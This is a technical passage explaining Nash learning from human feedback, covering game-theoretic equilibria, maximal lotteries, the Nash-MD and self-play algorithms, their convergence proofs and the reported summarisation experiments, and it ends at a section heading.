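The candidate in the max-min formula has to choose first, and these two facts don't rule out that its best guarantee is only 40%, as it is when randomising is forbidden. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 does rule this out. In a game like this one, the best payoff a player can guarantee by choosing first equals the best payoff it can guarantee by choosing second. The payoff from choosing first is at most one half and the payoff from choosing second is at least one half, so both are exactly one half.

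The theorem requires the payoff to be linear in each player's probabilities, which holds because a win rate is a weighted average. It also requires any mixture of two allowed policies to be an allowed policy. This is true if a policy can be any probability distribution over responses, but it may fail for neural networks of a fixed size, since there may be no setting of the weights that reproduces the average of two other networks' output distributions.

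If both players use $\pi^*$, neither can raise its payoff by switching to another policy. This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium, and it gives the method its name.

Munos and colleagues describe the target as a policy whose responses are "preferred over those generated by any competing policy". They count a win rate of exactly one half as preferred, so the guarantee is that the policy wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. It can still lose individual comparisons. For example, when the equilibrium policy draws C and the opponent gives B, it loses 75% of the time.

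Although the win rate is averaged over prompts, an equilibrium policy cannot make up for bad answers to some prompts with good answers to others. If the policy were weak on one prompt, an opponent could beat it there and copy it on every other prompt, which would bring the policy's overall win rate below one half. The equilibrium must therefore hold on every prompt, as long as a policy can choose its probabilities separately for each one.

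### Solving the game for the 40–35–25 population

In a cycle of three responses, the equilibrium probabilities make each response win exactly half the time against the mixture. A's win rate is 15 points above 50% against B and 10 points below 50% against C, so the two margins cancel if the policy produces B and C in the ratio 10 to 15. B's win rate is 15 points below 50% against A and 25 points above 50% against C, so A and C must be in the ratio 25 to 15. Together, the ratios give A, B and C the proportions 25 : 10 : 15, or 50%, 20% and 30%.

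| Response | Win rate against the equilibrium policy |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% + 0.3 × 40% = 50% |
| B | 0.5 × 35% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.3 × 75% = 50% |
| C | 0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × 25% + 0.3 × 50% = 50% |

Every mixture of the three responses also wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy, including the policy that always gives B, which is almost what reward maximisation produces for this population. The equilibrium policy's advantage over the B policy would show only against other opponents. For example, a policy that always gives A beats the B policy 65% of the time and the equilibrium policy 50% of the time. Comparing a Nash-trained model with a single reward-trained one can therefore miss what the method is meant to achieve.

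The equilibrium probabilities do not match the shares of first choices. B is the first choice of 35% of people but gets a probability of 20%, while C is the first choice of only 25% and gets 30%. Including B in the mixture stops an opponent from exploiting it by playing C. C's lead over A is the narrowest of the three, so a small probability of B is enough to cancel it.

### When the population changes

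Suppose the shares of the three groups shift from 40%, 35% and 25% to 42%, 32% and 26%. A now beats B 68% of the time, B beats C 74% and C beats A 58%, so the preferences still form a cycle. A's average win rate against the other two rises from 52.5% to 55%, and B's falls from 55% to 53%. This reverses their order in a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair.

| Shares of the three groups | Reward-trained policy, $\beta = 0.02$ | Equilibrium policy |
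|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | B 97% | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |
| 42%, 32%, 26% | A 94% | A 48%, B 16%, C 36% |

Three people in a hundred have changed their preference, and the reward-trained policy has almost completely replaced one answer with another. No probability in the equilibrium policy moves by more than six points. A KL-penalised reward policy also changes smoothly, and a larger $\beta$ would make the switch more gradual, but at the small values practitioners use, the switch is almost abrupt.

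Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of people, each of which cares about only one of the three pairwise comparisons among three responses. When the groups are equal in size, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the probability. If one group shrinks by 3 percentage points, one response loses 3 points and the other two gain 1.5 each. Pure reward maximisation instead picks one response if that group is slightly smaller than the others and a different one if it is slightly larger.

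They conclude that the equilibrium is less sensitive to who is in the population, but this holds only as long as no pairwise majority reverses. With population shares of 49%, 29% and 22%, C still beats A by 51% to 49%, and the equilibrium is A 56%, B 2% and C 42%. If two people in a hundred change their minds, making the shares 51%, 28% and 21%, A beats both of the others and the equilibrium always chooses it, so C's probability drops from 42% to zero. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same solution, applied to leaderboards of language models, can change sharply when the weight given to each group of users shifts slightly. Reward maximisation also changes abruptly, but it does so when two average win rates cross, whereas the equilibrium can jump when a pairwise majority reverses.

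### When the equilibrium is a single response

In the last example A was a Condorcet winner, and when there is one, the equilibrium policy always gives it. A policy that sometimes gave another response would lose to one that always gives the Condorcet winner, because the second policy ties when their responses match and wins more than half the time when they differ. This is true however small the majorities are. In Liu and colleagues' example with four responses, response 4 is preferred to each of the others only 51% to 53% of the time, and it still gets a probability of 1. Nash learning without a KL penalty produces varied responses only when there is a cycle or a tie.

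Ties can also allow more than one solution. If two responses split the population evenly and each beat every other response, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) cites a 1997 theorem that the solution is unique whenever an odd number of voters rank the options without ties.

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the response with the highest score is preferred to every other response more than half the time. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, and without a KL penalty, Nash learning and reward maximisation both produce it.

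The Nash equilibrium and a reward model can disagree even when there is a Condorcet winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the equilibrium is to choose blue every time. But red beats green unanimously, so its average win rate is 70%, against 60% for blue. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs therefore ranks red first.

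Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a failure of RLHF, since a majority ranks blue first. However, someone who wanted a broadly acceptable answer could reasonably prefer red, because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Their stronger point is that green decides the outcome although nobody ranks it first. Without green, the reward model would also choose blue.

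### When policies cannot do everything

Even under Bradley–Terry, maximising reward and finding the equilibrium can lead to different policies if the probabilities a policy can assign to responses are restricted. Munos and colleagues construct a case with a poor, a decent and an excellent response, with scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. The excellent response beats the poor one 90% of the time and the decent one 82% of the time, and the decent one beats the poor one 67% of the time. Without restrictions, the best policy by either standard always gives the excellent response.

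Now suppose that a policy must give the poor response exactly twice as often as the excellent one. Two extreme options remain:

| Policy | Average score | Win rate against the other policy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor 2/3, excellent 1/3 | 0.73 | 49.5% |
| Always decent | 0.69 | 50.5% |

Reward maximisation selects the gamble, while the equilibrium policy always gives the decent response. The excellent response's score is more than three times the decent one's, but it beats the poor response only 90% of the time, compared with 67% for the decent one. Scores have no upper limit, so a very high score can make up for many bad answers in an average, whereas a response cannot win more than 100% of its comparisons.

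Bradley–Terry scores measure how consistently people choose one response over another, not how much they would gain from it, so the higher average score does not prove that people are better off with the gamble. The exact two-to-one rule is artificial, but Munos and colleagues point out that a KL penalty can impose a softer version of it by keeping the policy close to the proportions in its reference policy.

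### Adding the KL penalty

Munos and colleagues keep the KL penalty from RLHF. In the penalised game, each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{P}_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) + \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The opponent's penalty has a plus sign because it counts as a gain for $\pi$. The payoffs still add up to 1, and two identical policies still get one half each. The weight $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$ in RLHF, but they are not on the same scale, because $\tau$ weighs the penalty against a win rate and $\beta$ weighs it against a score.

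This game has exactly one equilibrium. If there were two, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, neither could lose to the other, so both would score exactly one half against $\pi_1$. The policy halfway between them would have a win rate against $\pi_1$ equal to the average of theirs, but a KL divergence lower than the average of theirs, because the divergence is strictly convex. It would therefore score more than one half against $\pi_1$, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi_1$ is an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness by a more general argument, using a 1965 theorem on concave games.

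The solution satisfies an equation that resembles the RLHF optimum:

$$\pi^*_\tau(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi^*_\tau \mid x)/\tau\big)$$

A response's win rate against the equilibrium policy replaces its score. The policy appears on both sides of the formula, so finding it requires an iterative algorithm.

If the reference policy suggests two drinks equally often and coffee is preferred 73% of the time, the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$ suggests coffee 73% of the time. The equilibrium suggests it only 56% of the time at $\tau = 1$, and reaches 73% when $\tau$ is lowered to 0.23. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between any two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$, or about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$. This limits the damage from a response that the preference model badly overrates, though at $\tau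 = 0.01$ the limit is too large to matter. RLHF has no such fixed limit, because a reward model can give a response any score.

For the 40–35–25 population and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, the penalty has this effect:

| $\tau$ | A | B | C | Lowest win rate against any rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 32% | 47.2% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% | 47.5% |
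| 0.01 | 51% | 21% | 28% | 49.7% |
| No penalty | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The last column counts only what people prefer, without the penalties, and there the guarantee of never losing no longer holds. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, make this their main objection to earlier Nash methods, most of which solve the penalised game. They call the original guarantee "robust alignment" and designed their algorithm to recover it.

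The loss is small here because the reference policy is already close to the equilibrium. If the reference instead gives C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, the solution at $\tau = 0.1$ is A 6%, B 31% and C 63%. A rival that always gives B beats this policy 65% of the time, but it scores below one half in the penalised game because it is penalised 0.30 for moving so far from the reference.

A weaker guarantee survives. Since the equilibrium policy gets at least one half in the penalised game, its actual win rate satisfies

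$$\mathcal{P}(\pi^*_\tau \succ \pi') \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

To beat the penalised equilibrium policy, another policy must diverge further from the reference policy than the equilibrium does. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise compares the equilibrium only with policies that diverge no further than it does. The reference policy has zero divergence from itself, so the equilibrium policy beats it unless the two are identical. In the lopsided example, the equilibrium policy wins 56% of comparisons with the reference.

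The penalty also selects one equilibrium when the original game has several. If the only two possible responses split the population evenly, every mixture of them is an equilibrium of the original game, but the solution of the penalised game keeps the reference policy's proportions. More generally, as $\tau$ approaches zero, the solution approaches the original equilibrium that is closest to the reference. However small $\tau$ becomes, the policy can never produce a response to which the reference gives zero probability, because the penalty would be infinite.

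### From voting theory to language models

The idea comes from the study of elections. In 1965, Germain Kreweras proposed that when majorities form a cycle, voters should choose the winner by a lottery whose odds solve a game between the candidates. According to Brandl and Brandt, his version depended only on which candidate wins each pair. In the 40–35–25 population, that reduces the game to rock, paper, scissors, and each response gets a probability of one third.

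Peter Fishburn's 1984 version also uses the size of each majority, and voting theorists call its solution a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery $p$ satisfies $p^\top M \ge 0$, where each entry of the matrix $M$ is the number of voters who prefer the row's candidate minus the number who prefer the column's. A lottery's win rate is one half plus half its average margin as a share of the voters, so the condition means that the lottery wins at least half the time against every candidate. For the 40–35–25 population, the maximal lottery is again 50%, 20% and 30%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove more generally that Nash learning without a KL penalty produces a maximal lottery for each prompt.

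Several other researchers rediscovered the idea in the 1990s. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) presents maximal lotteries as a possible resolution of an eighteenth-century dispute between Borda, who ranked candidates by points, and Condorcet, who insisted on pairwise majorities. Their methods disagree in the colour example, where red wins by Borda's and blue by Condorcet's.

The concept entered machine learning through duelling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. A search engine faces this problem when it mixes two rankings of results and records which one users click on more. Earlier algorithms mostly assumed that a Condorcet winner existed. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues dropped that assumption and sought what they called a von Neumann winner, a randomised choice that beats or ties every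 option. They also extended the idea to policies, which choose an option according to the context, such as what the engine knows about a user. The winner is then a probability distribution over a fixed set of policies, so it exists even if no single policy in the set is equivalent to the mixture.

Choosing by lottery suits a system that answers the same kind of question thousands of times better than it suits a single decision, such as choosing a president. Language models already draw their responses at random, so a lottery over responses needs no new mechanism.

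Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where they called it the minimax winner and tested it on simulated control tasks. The options in their game are whole sequences of actions, so people can judge a robot's behaviour from start to finish. They prove that the game has a solution in which both players use the same strategy, so training needs only one policy, playing against itself. They also show that a single policy can replace a distribution over policies with no loss in quality, provided that mixtures of allowed policies are also allowed.

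Munos and colleagues applied the concept to language models in December 2023. Their version combines a learned preference model with the KL penalty, which the voting theorists had no reason to include.

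## Finding the equilibrium by self-play and by Nash mirror descent

With three responses, a little arithmetic gives the equilibrium. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses, so training has to approach the equilibrium through many small improvements. This is harder than maximising a reward, because what counts as an improvement depends on the opponent, and the opponent changes during training.

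### Chasing the latest policy

The obvious method, training each new policy to beat the previous one, can cycle. In the 40–35–25 population, suppose training starts with a policy that always gives A. The best reply is to always give C, which wins 60% of the time. The best reply to C is B, which wins 75% of the time, and the best reply to B is A, which wins 65% of the time. After three rounds, training is back at the starting policy, even though each new policy clearly beat the one before it.

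Smaller steps do not cure this. A gentler update multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its win rate against the current policy, times a step size $\eta$:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, \mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

The policy now drifts around the cycle instead of jumping, but it does not approach the equilibrium of 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. In this population, the equilibrium policy wins exactly half the time against any current policy, and so does the current policy against itself. The update therefore produces no net movement towards the equilibrium, and the curvature of the exponential moves the policy slightly further away. From a policy that gives each response a third of the time, one step with $\eta = 1$ raises the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy from 0.0690 to 0.0696, and every later step raises it further.

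### Averaging over past policies

A policy that circles the equilibrium can still reveal where it is, because the average of all the policies so far can converge even if the latest one does not. Fictitious play, the oldest method of this kind, repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of all past policies. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) traces it to Brown, who proposed it in 1949 as a way for computers to solve two-player zero-sum games. These are the results for the 40–35–25 population if the first policy always gives C and ties go to the earlier letter:

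| Rounds | Average share of A | B | C | Win rate of the strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 53.5% |
| 30 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 51.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 17% | 33% | 50.8% |

The average gets close to the equilibrium, but the policy in each round still gives only one response. The policy switches responses less often as the rounds go on, and the hundred rounds end with 22 of A followed by 14 of C.

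Robinson proved that fictitious play converges in every zero-sum game, but her proof guarantees only a slow rate. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after $t$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) disproves the general form of the conjecture, but it was still open in 2018 for natural ways of breaking ties.

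No-regret algorithms have better guarantees. A learner's regret is the amount by which its average win rate falls short of the win rate the best single response would have had against the same opponents. An algorithm is no-regret if this gap shrinks to zero over time. The exponential update above is no-regret if the step size is small enough.

Low regret implies that the average policy is close to the equilibrium. A learner that plays against itself wins exactly half the time. If its regret is one percentage point, the best single response would have won 51% of the time against the learner's past policies, and therefore against their average. So no opponent beats the average policy more than 51% of the time. The average policy can therefore approach the equilibrium even when the latest policy from the same update moves away from it.

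The average policy is three numbers when there are only three responses, but for language models it is a collection of networks, and using it means picking one at random for each prompt. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a copy from each of 10,000 training steps would fill 140 terabytes. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives this as the reason last-iterate convergence is crucial for large networks.

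### One learner playing against itself

Swamy and colleagues used the symmetry of the preference game to prove that one learner, trained against itself, is enough to find the equilibrium. Training two models against each other takes twice the memory and tends to be unstable.

If two learners start with the same policy and follow the same no-regret algorithm, each faces an opponent identical to itself in the first round. Because the preference model is antisymmetric, each response has the same win rate for both learners, so they make the same update and remain identical. The same happens in every later round, so only one learner needs to be trained. If the algorithm makes random choices, the argument still holds as long as both learners use the same random numbers.

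The no-regret algorithm determines how fast the average of the single learner's policies converges. With the exponential update, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. If one option beats all the others by a clear margin, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, so allowing for cycles slows convergence little when there are none.

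The practical algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several responses from the current policy and rewards each with its average win rate against the others. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise this reward. Suppose a policy answers one prompt with A, A, B and C, and the preference model returns the 40–35–25 win rates, where A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% and C beats A 60%. Each A gets a reward of (0.50 + 0.65 + 0.40)/3 = 0.52, while B and C get 0.48 each. If the policy gave B more often, A's reward would rise and C's would fall. A fixed reward model would keep scoring the three responses the same way as the policy changed.

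Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. To reduce the number of comparisons, they judged each new attempt against a queue of recent ones, usually 10 to 100. This does not work for language models because responses to different prompts are not comparable, so training has to sample at least two responses to each prompt.

They compared SPO with a reward model that trained continuously on fresh comparisons, which is a stronger baseline than the usual RLHF procedure:

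- **Three options in a cycle.** SPO's choices, averaged over the whole training run, almost exactly matched the equilibrium for a range of population mixes. The policy trained with a reward model typically ended up choosing one option.
- **A cycle for a walking robot.** A four-legged robot's final position lost to any position up to 45 degrees ahead of it around a circle. During training, the robot's final position swept around the full circle again and again. The policy was chasing itself, and only the average over time had the even spread of an equilibrium.
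- **Preferences based on a true reward.** SPO learned as fast as the reward-model method or faster, although this setting should favour a reward model.
- **Random errors in the comparisons.** SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors across many comparisons, while SPO uses each comparison directly.
- **A rule about part of an attempt.** The robot had to collect as much reward as possible while staying below a limit in the last quarter of the attempt. SPO learned to do this consistently, and the reward-model method often did not, because its reward model scored each moment separately.

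The first two results confirm the theory, including its main limitation, that only the average policy converges. SPO as implemented returns the single policy that did best on validation data instead of the average. That is reasonable when there is one best behaviour, but the theorem does not cover it when preferences form a cycle. Swamy and colleagues point out that a more elaborate update, optimistic mirror descent, can make the final policy converge too.

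### How Nash-MD makes the final policy converge

Munos and colleagues use the KL penalty to stop the circling. In the penalised game, each update pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, and this pull can overcome the outward drift. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a variant of mirror descent, a family of methods in which each update improves the objective but is penalised for moving away from a starting point. When KL divergence measures that movement, mirror descent multiplies probabilities by exponentials, as in the update above.

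One step of Nash-MD has three parts. It begins by blending the current policy with the reference policy:

$$\tilde{\pi}_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\,1-\eta\tau}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,\eta\tau}$$

This is a geometric mixture, a weighted average of the log-probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The weight on the reference policy is the step size $\eta$ times the penalty weight $\tau$. Next, the algorithm computes each response's win rate against the mixture. It then multiplies the mixture's probabilities by the exponentials of these win rates:

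$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde{\pi}_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, \mathcal{P}(y \succ \tilde{\pi}_t)\big)$$

Suppose the current policy for the 40–35–25 population is 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, and the reference policy gives each response a third of the time. Suppose also that $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Mixture with the reference | 0.573 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
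| Win rate against the mixture | 51.1% | 46.7% | 50.4% |
| Exponential of the win rate | 1.666 | 1.596 | 1.655 |
| New policy | 0.579 | 0.206 | 0.214 |

A's new probability is 0.573 × 1.666 = 0.955 divided by 1.649, the sum of the three products, which gives about 0.58. The new policy is about (0.58, 0.21, 0.21). The equilibrium of the penalised game is (0.44, 0.32, 0.24), and the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy falls from 0.059 to 0.048. B becomes slightly more probable even though it loses more often than the other two, because the blending step raises its probability more than its low win rate lowers it.

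Repeating the step with $\eta = 1$ would bring the policy to about (0.44, 0.33, 0.23), which is near but not at the equilibrium. A fixed step leaves an error because the opponent is the mixture, not the policy itself. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the step size over time, to $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$. The mixture's weight on the reference is then $2/(t+2)$, whatever the value of $\tau$. At the first update ($t = 0$), the weight is 1, so the opponent is the reference policy. By $t = 98$ the weight is 2%, so the policy plays almost entirely against itself.

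### The convergence bound

With this schedule, Munos and colleagues prove that the policy after $T$ updates satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_T\big) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2 (T+1)}$$

where $\pi^*_\tau$ is the equilibrium of the penalised game. The bound applies to the final policy, so there is no need to store earlier ones.

The proof tracks the divergence from the equilibrium through one step. Blending with the reference policy gives

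$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \| \tilde{\pi}_t) \le (1-\eta\tau)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_t) + \eta\tau\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{\pi}_t \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

The exponential update then adds at most

$$\eta\big[\tfrac{1}{2} - \mathcal{P}(\pi^*_\tau \succ \tilde{\pi}_t)\big] + 2\eta^2$$

Together, the two square brackets equal $\eta$ times one half minus the equilibrium's payoff against the mixture in the penalised game. The equilibrium gets at least one half against any opponent, so this quantity is never positive and can be dropped. That leaves

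$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_t) + 2\eta^2$$

Each step removes a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the remaining distance and adds an error of at most $2\eta^2$. Larger steps make faster progress but leave a larger error, and the schedule balances the two. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives the bound.

The bound is very loose. In the worked example, the bound on the divergence after the step is 0.9 × 0.059 + 2 = 2.05, while the actual value was 0.048. For the language model experiment by Munos and colleagues, which used $\tau = 0.008$ and 10,000 training steps, the bound is 12.5, far too large to guarantee a policy near the equilibrium. The theorem also assumes that each update uses exact win rates and changes every response's probability freely, which is impossible for a language model. It is mainly useful for showing that the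 method moves toward the equilibrium without cycling around it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes later algorithms whose error shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

### The difference from ordinary mirror descent

Ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game has almost the same update as Nash-MD. It also starts from the mixture, but it uses each response's win rate against the current policy rather than against the mixture. In the worked example, the win rates would be 51%, 46% and 51%, and the new policy would be (0.579, 0.205, 0.216), practically the same as Nash-MD's.

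The change matters more for the proof, because it allows the exponential update in Nash-MD to be treated as a step from the mixture that depends only on win rates. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the error is at most $2\eta^2$. An ordinary mirror descent step starts at the current policy, so it also includes the penalty's gradient, $\tau \log(\pi_t(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, which can be very large for a response that the reference policy almost never gives.

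Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, proved that the final policy of ordinary mirror descent converges in the penalised game, although *EGPO* reports only convergence on average for this method. Their error bound depends on the probability of the reference policy's rarest response. With three equally probable responses and $\tau = 0.1$, the bound is four times Nash-MD's. If a language model's rarest response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound is about 300,000 times Nash-MD's. These are upper limits, so they do not show that ordinary mirror descent is that much slower in practice.

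### Nash-MD for language models

A language model cannot update every response's probability at once, so Munos and colleagues replace the exact step with a policy gradient, the kind of update that RLHF already uses. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt $x$ from the training set.
2. Sample one response $y$ from the current policy and another, $y'$, from the opponent, which is a mixture of the current and reference policies.
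3. Ask the preference model for the probability that $y$ beats $y'$.
4. Change the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\Big(\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)$$

The gradient outside the brackets points in the direction that makes $y$ more probable, and the number in brackets determines how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. Subtracting one half, the win rate of a response against an identical response, reduces the noise without a value network. If people can judge the responses immediately, their choice can replace the preference model's probability.

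Suppose $y$ has a 70% chance of beating $y'$ and $\tau = 0.008$. The first two terms give 0.2. The penalty cancels this when the log-ratio reaches 25, and the update then stops making $y$ more probable. For a 100-token response, this is equivalent to making each token about 28% more probable than under the reference policy.

This version simplifies Nash-MD in two ways. The exact method finds the best new policy against a fixed mixture before changing the mixture, while the practical version takes a single gradient step. The practical version also sets the mixture's weight on the reference policy with a separate constant, $\beta$, which is not the KL weight of RLHF. At $\beta = 0$ the policy plays against itself, and at $\beta = 1$ it learns a best response to the reference policy. In the theorem this weight shrinks towards zero, but Munos and colleagues leave shrinking it in the practical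 version for future work.

A neural network also restricts which policies are possible, and the convergence proof does not account for this. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies pure self-play with policy gradients under more realistic assumptions. Its proof that the final policy converges requires a sufficiently strong KL penalty. It is unclear whether self-play itself needs this penalty or only the proof does, but in the paper's small artificial game, none of the existing methods tested, including Nash-MD, improved steadily throughout training.

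### Sampling from the mixture

A system can easily sample from an ordinary average of two policies by picking one at random and using it to generate the whole response. This method does not work for a geometric mixture, and computing the mixture's probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible response.

Munos and colleagues instead mix the current policy and the reference one token at a time. Each model computes logits for the next token from the prompt and the text so far. The method averages the two sets of logits, with weight $1-\beta$ on the current policy and $\beta$ on the reference, then converts the result to probabilities and samples a token. For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens and $\beta = 0.125$. If the current policy gives one of them an 80% chance and the reference gives it 50%, the mixture gives it 77%.

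Mixing the models token by token does not give exactly the mixture in the theorem. Suppose both models begin with "coffee" or "tea" equally often and agree on what follows "coffee". After "tea", one adds "with milk" 90% of the time and the other 10%. The exact geometric mixture with equal weights favours responses that both models find probable, so it begins with "tea" only 37.5% of the time. The token-by-token version begins with "tea" 50% of the time, because its first-token probabilities do not account for the later disagreement. Munos and colleagues did not analyse how much this difference matters.

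The procedure is also slow because two models have to run for every token of the opponent's response. In RLHF, the reference model only has to score finished text, which is much faster. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language model tests for this reason. They estimated that the available implementation would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration for a 4-billion-parameter model.

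### Nash-EMA

Munos and colleagues also tried Nash-EMA, an approximation to fictitious play. The opponent is a single network whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the policy's past parameters. After each update, the opponent's parameters move a small fraction of the way towards the policy's, for example 0.1%. The method needs only one extra copy of the network, which can generate text at normal speed.

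Averaging the parameters of several networks is not the same as averaging their output probabilities. If one network always gives A and another always gives C, a network with the average of their parameters may not give each response half the time. The convergence proof for fictitious play therefore does not apply to parameter averaging, which was tried because it often works well in other areas of deep learning.

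### The 2023 summarisation experiment

To test these algorithms, Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They first trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. At best, the preference model agreed with people on 78% of test comparisons and the reward model on 76%. The policies started from a smaller model already trained on human-written summaries, which also served as the reference policy. They ran every method for 10,000 training steps.

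PaLM 2 Large then judged the results. Each win rate comes from 2,000 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points.

| Opponent's weight on the initial model ($\beta$) | Win rate against the RLHF model | Win rate against the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
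| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (best response to the initial model) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The judge preferred the best Nash-MD model to the RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Pure self-play roughly tied with RLHF, and the best response to the initial model lost badly. The final Nash-EMA policies won 46.8% and 32.0% of their comparisons with RLHF, depending on how quickly the average moved. The moving-average networks themselves won 47.7% and 51.0%.

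Nash-MD with $\beta = 0.125$ also beat each of the other 12 models in the comparison. Its narrowest win, 53.0%, was over the version with $\beta = 0.375$. An equilibrium policy should not lose to any opponent, so this is the right kind of test, but none of these opponents was trained specifically to beat it. The tournament showed little sign of cycles. RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat one of the Nash-EMA averages, and that average beat RLHF, but no margin was larger than 1.2 points, which is well within the sampling error.

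The best response did worst, probably because its training stalled. Once a policy beats a weak opponent almost every time, the comparisons contain little information about how to improve further. Munos and colleagues suggest that the best response exploited the preference model's errors by overfitting to one opponent. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the best response scored lower than pure self-play on the number it was trained to maximise. According to the preference model, with the KL penalty included, it scored 93.3% against the initial model, while pure self-play scored 98.1%.

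The 59.8% is weaker evidence that Nash learning is better than RLHF. It is the best of several settings, and the dip to 51.9% at $\beta = 0.25$, between two higher results, suggests that training runs differ by several points for reasons unrelated to $\beta$. The two approaches also used different learned models and different penalty weights. Results also depended on the judge. Self-play scored 74.1% against RLHF under the penalised training preference model, but only 48.9% under PaLM 2. Part of this gap may be due to the penalty, and part to self-play learning the preference model's mistakes. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either approach is superior, which would take larger experiments. They did not fully tune each method or have people judge the summaries.

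Shani and colleagues got mixed results on a different task. They trained small models to act as a teacher in simulated conversations with a student, and another language model judged the conversations. When training used feedback on individual turns, Nash-MD won only 37.2% of its comparisons with RLHF. Shani and colleagues attribute this to an inaccurate preference model, whose errors Nash-MD followed further than RLHF did. When training used feedback on whole conversations, ordinary mirror descent beat RLHF 56.7% of the time. A version that played against a mixture, as Nash-MD does, beat ordinary mirror descent 56.1% of the time. They suspect that the mixture helps because its responses are more varied, which makes each comparison more informative than one between two nearly identical conversations.

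## Practical equilibrium algorithms for language models and their results

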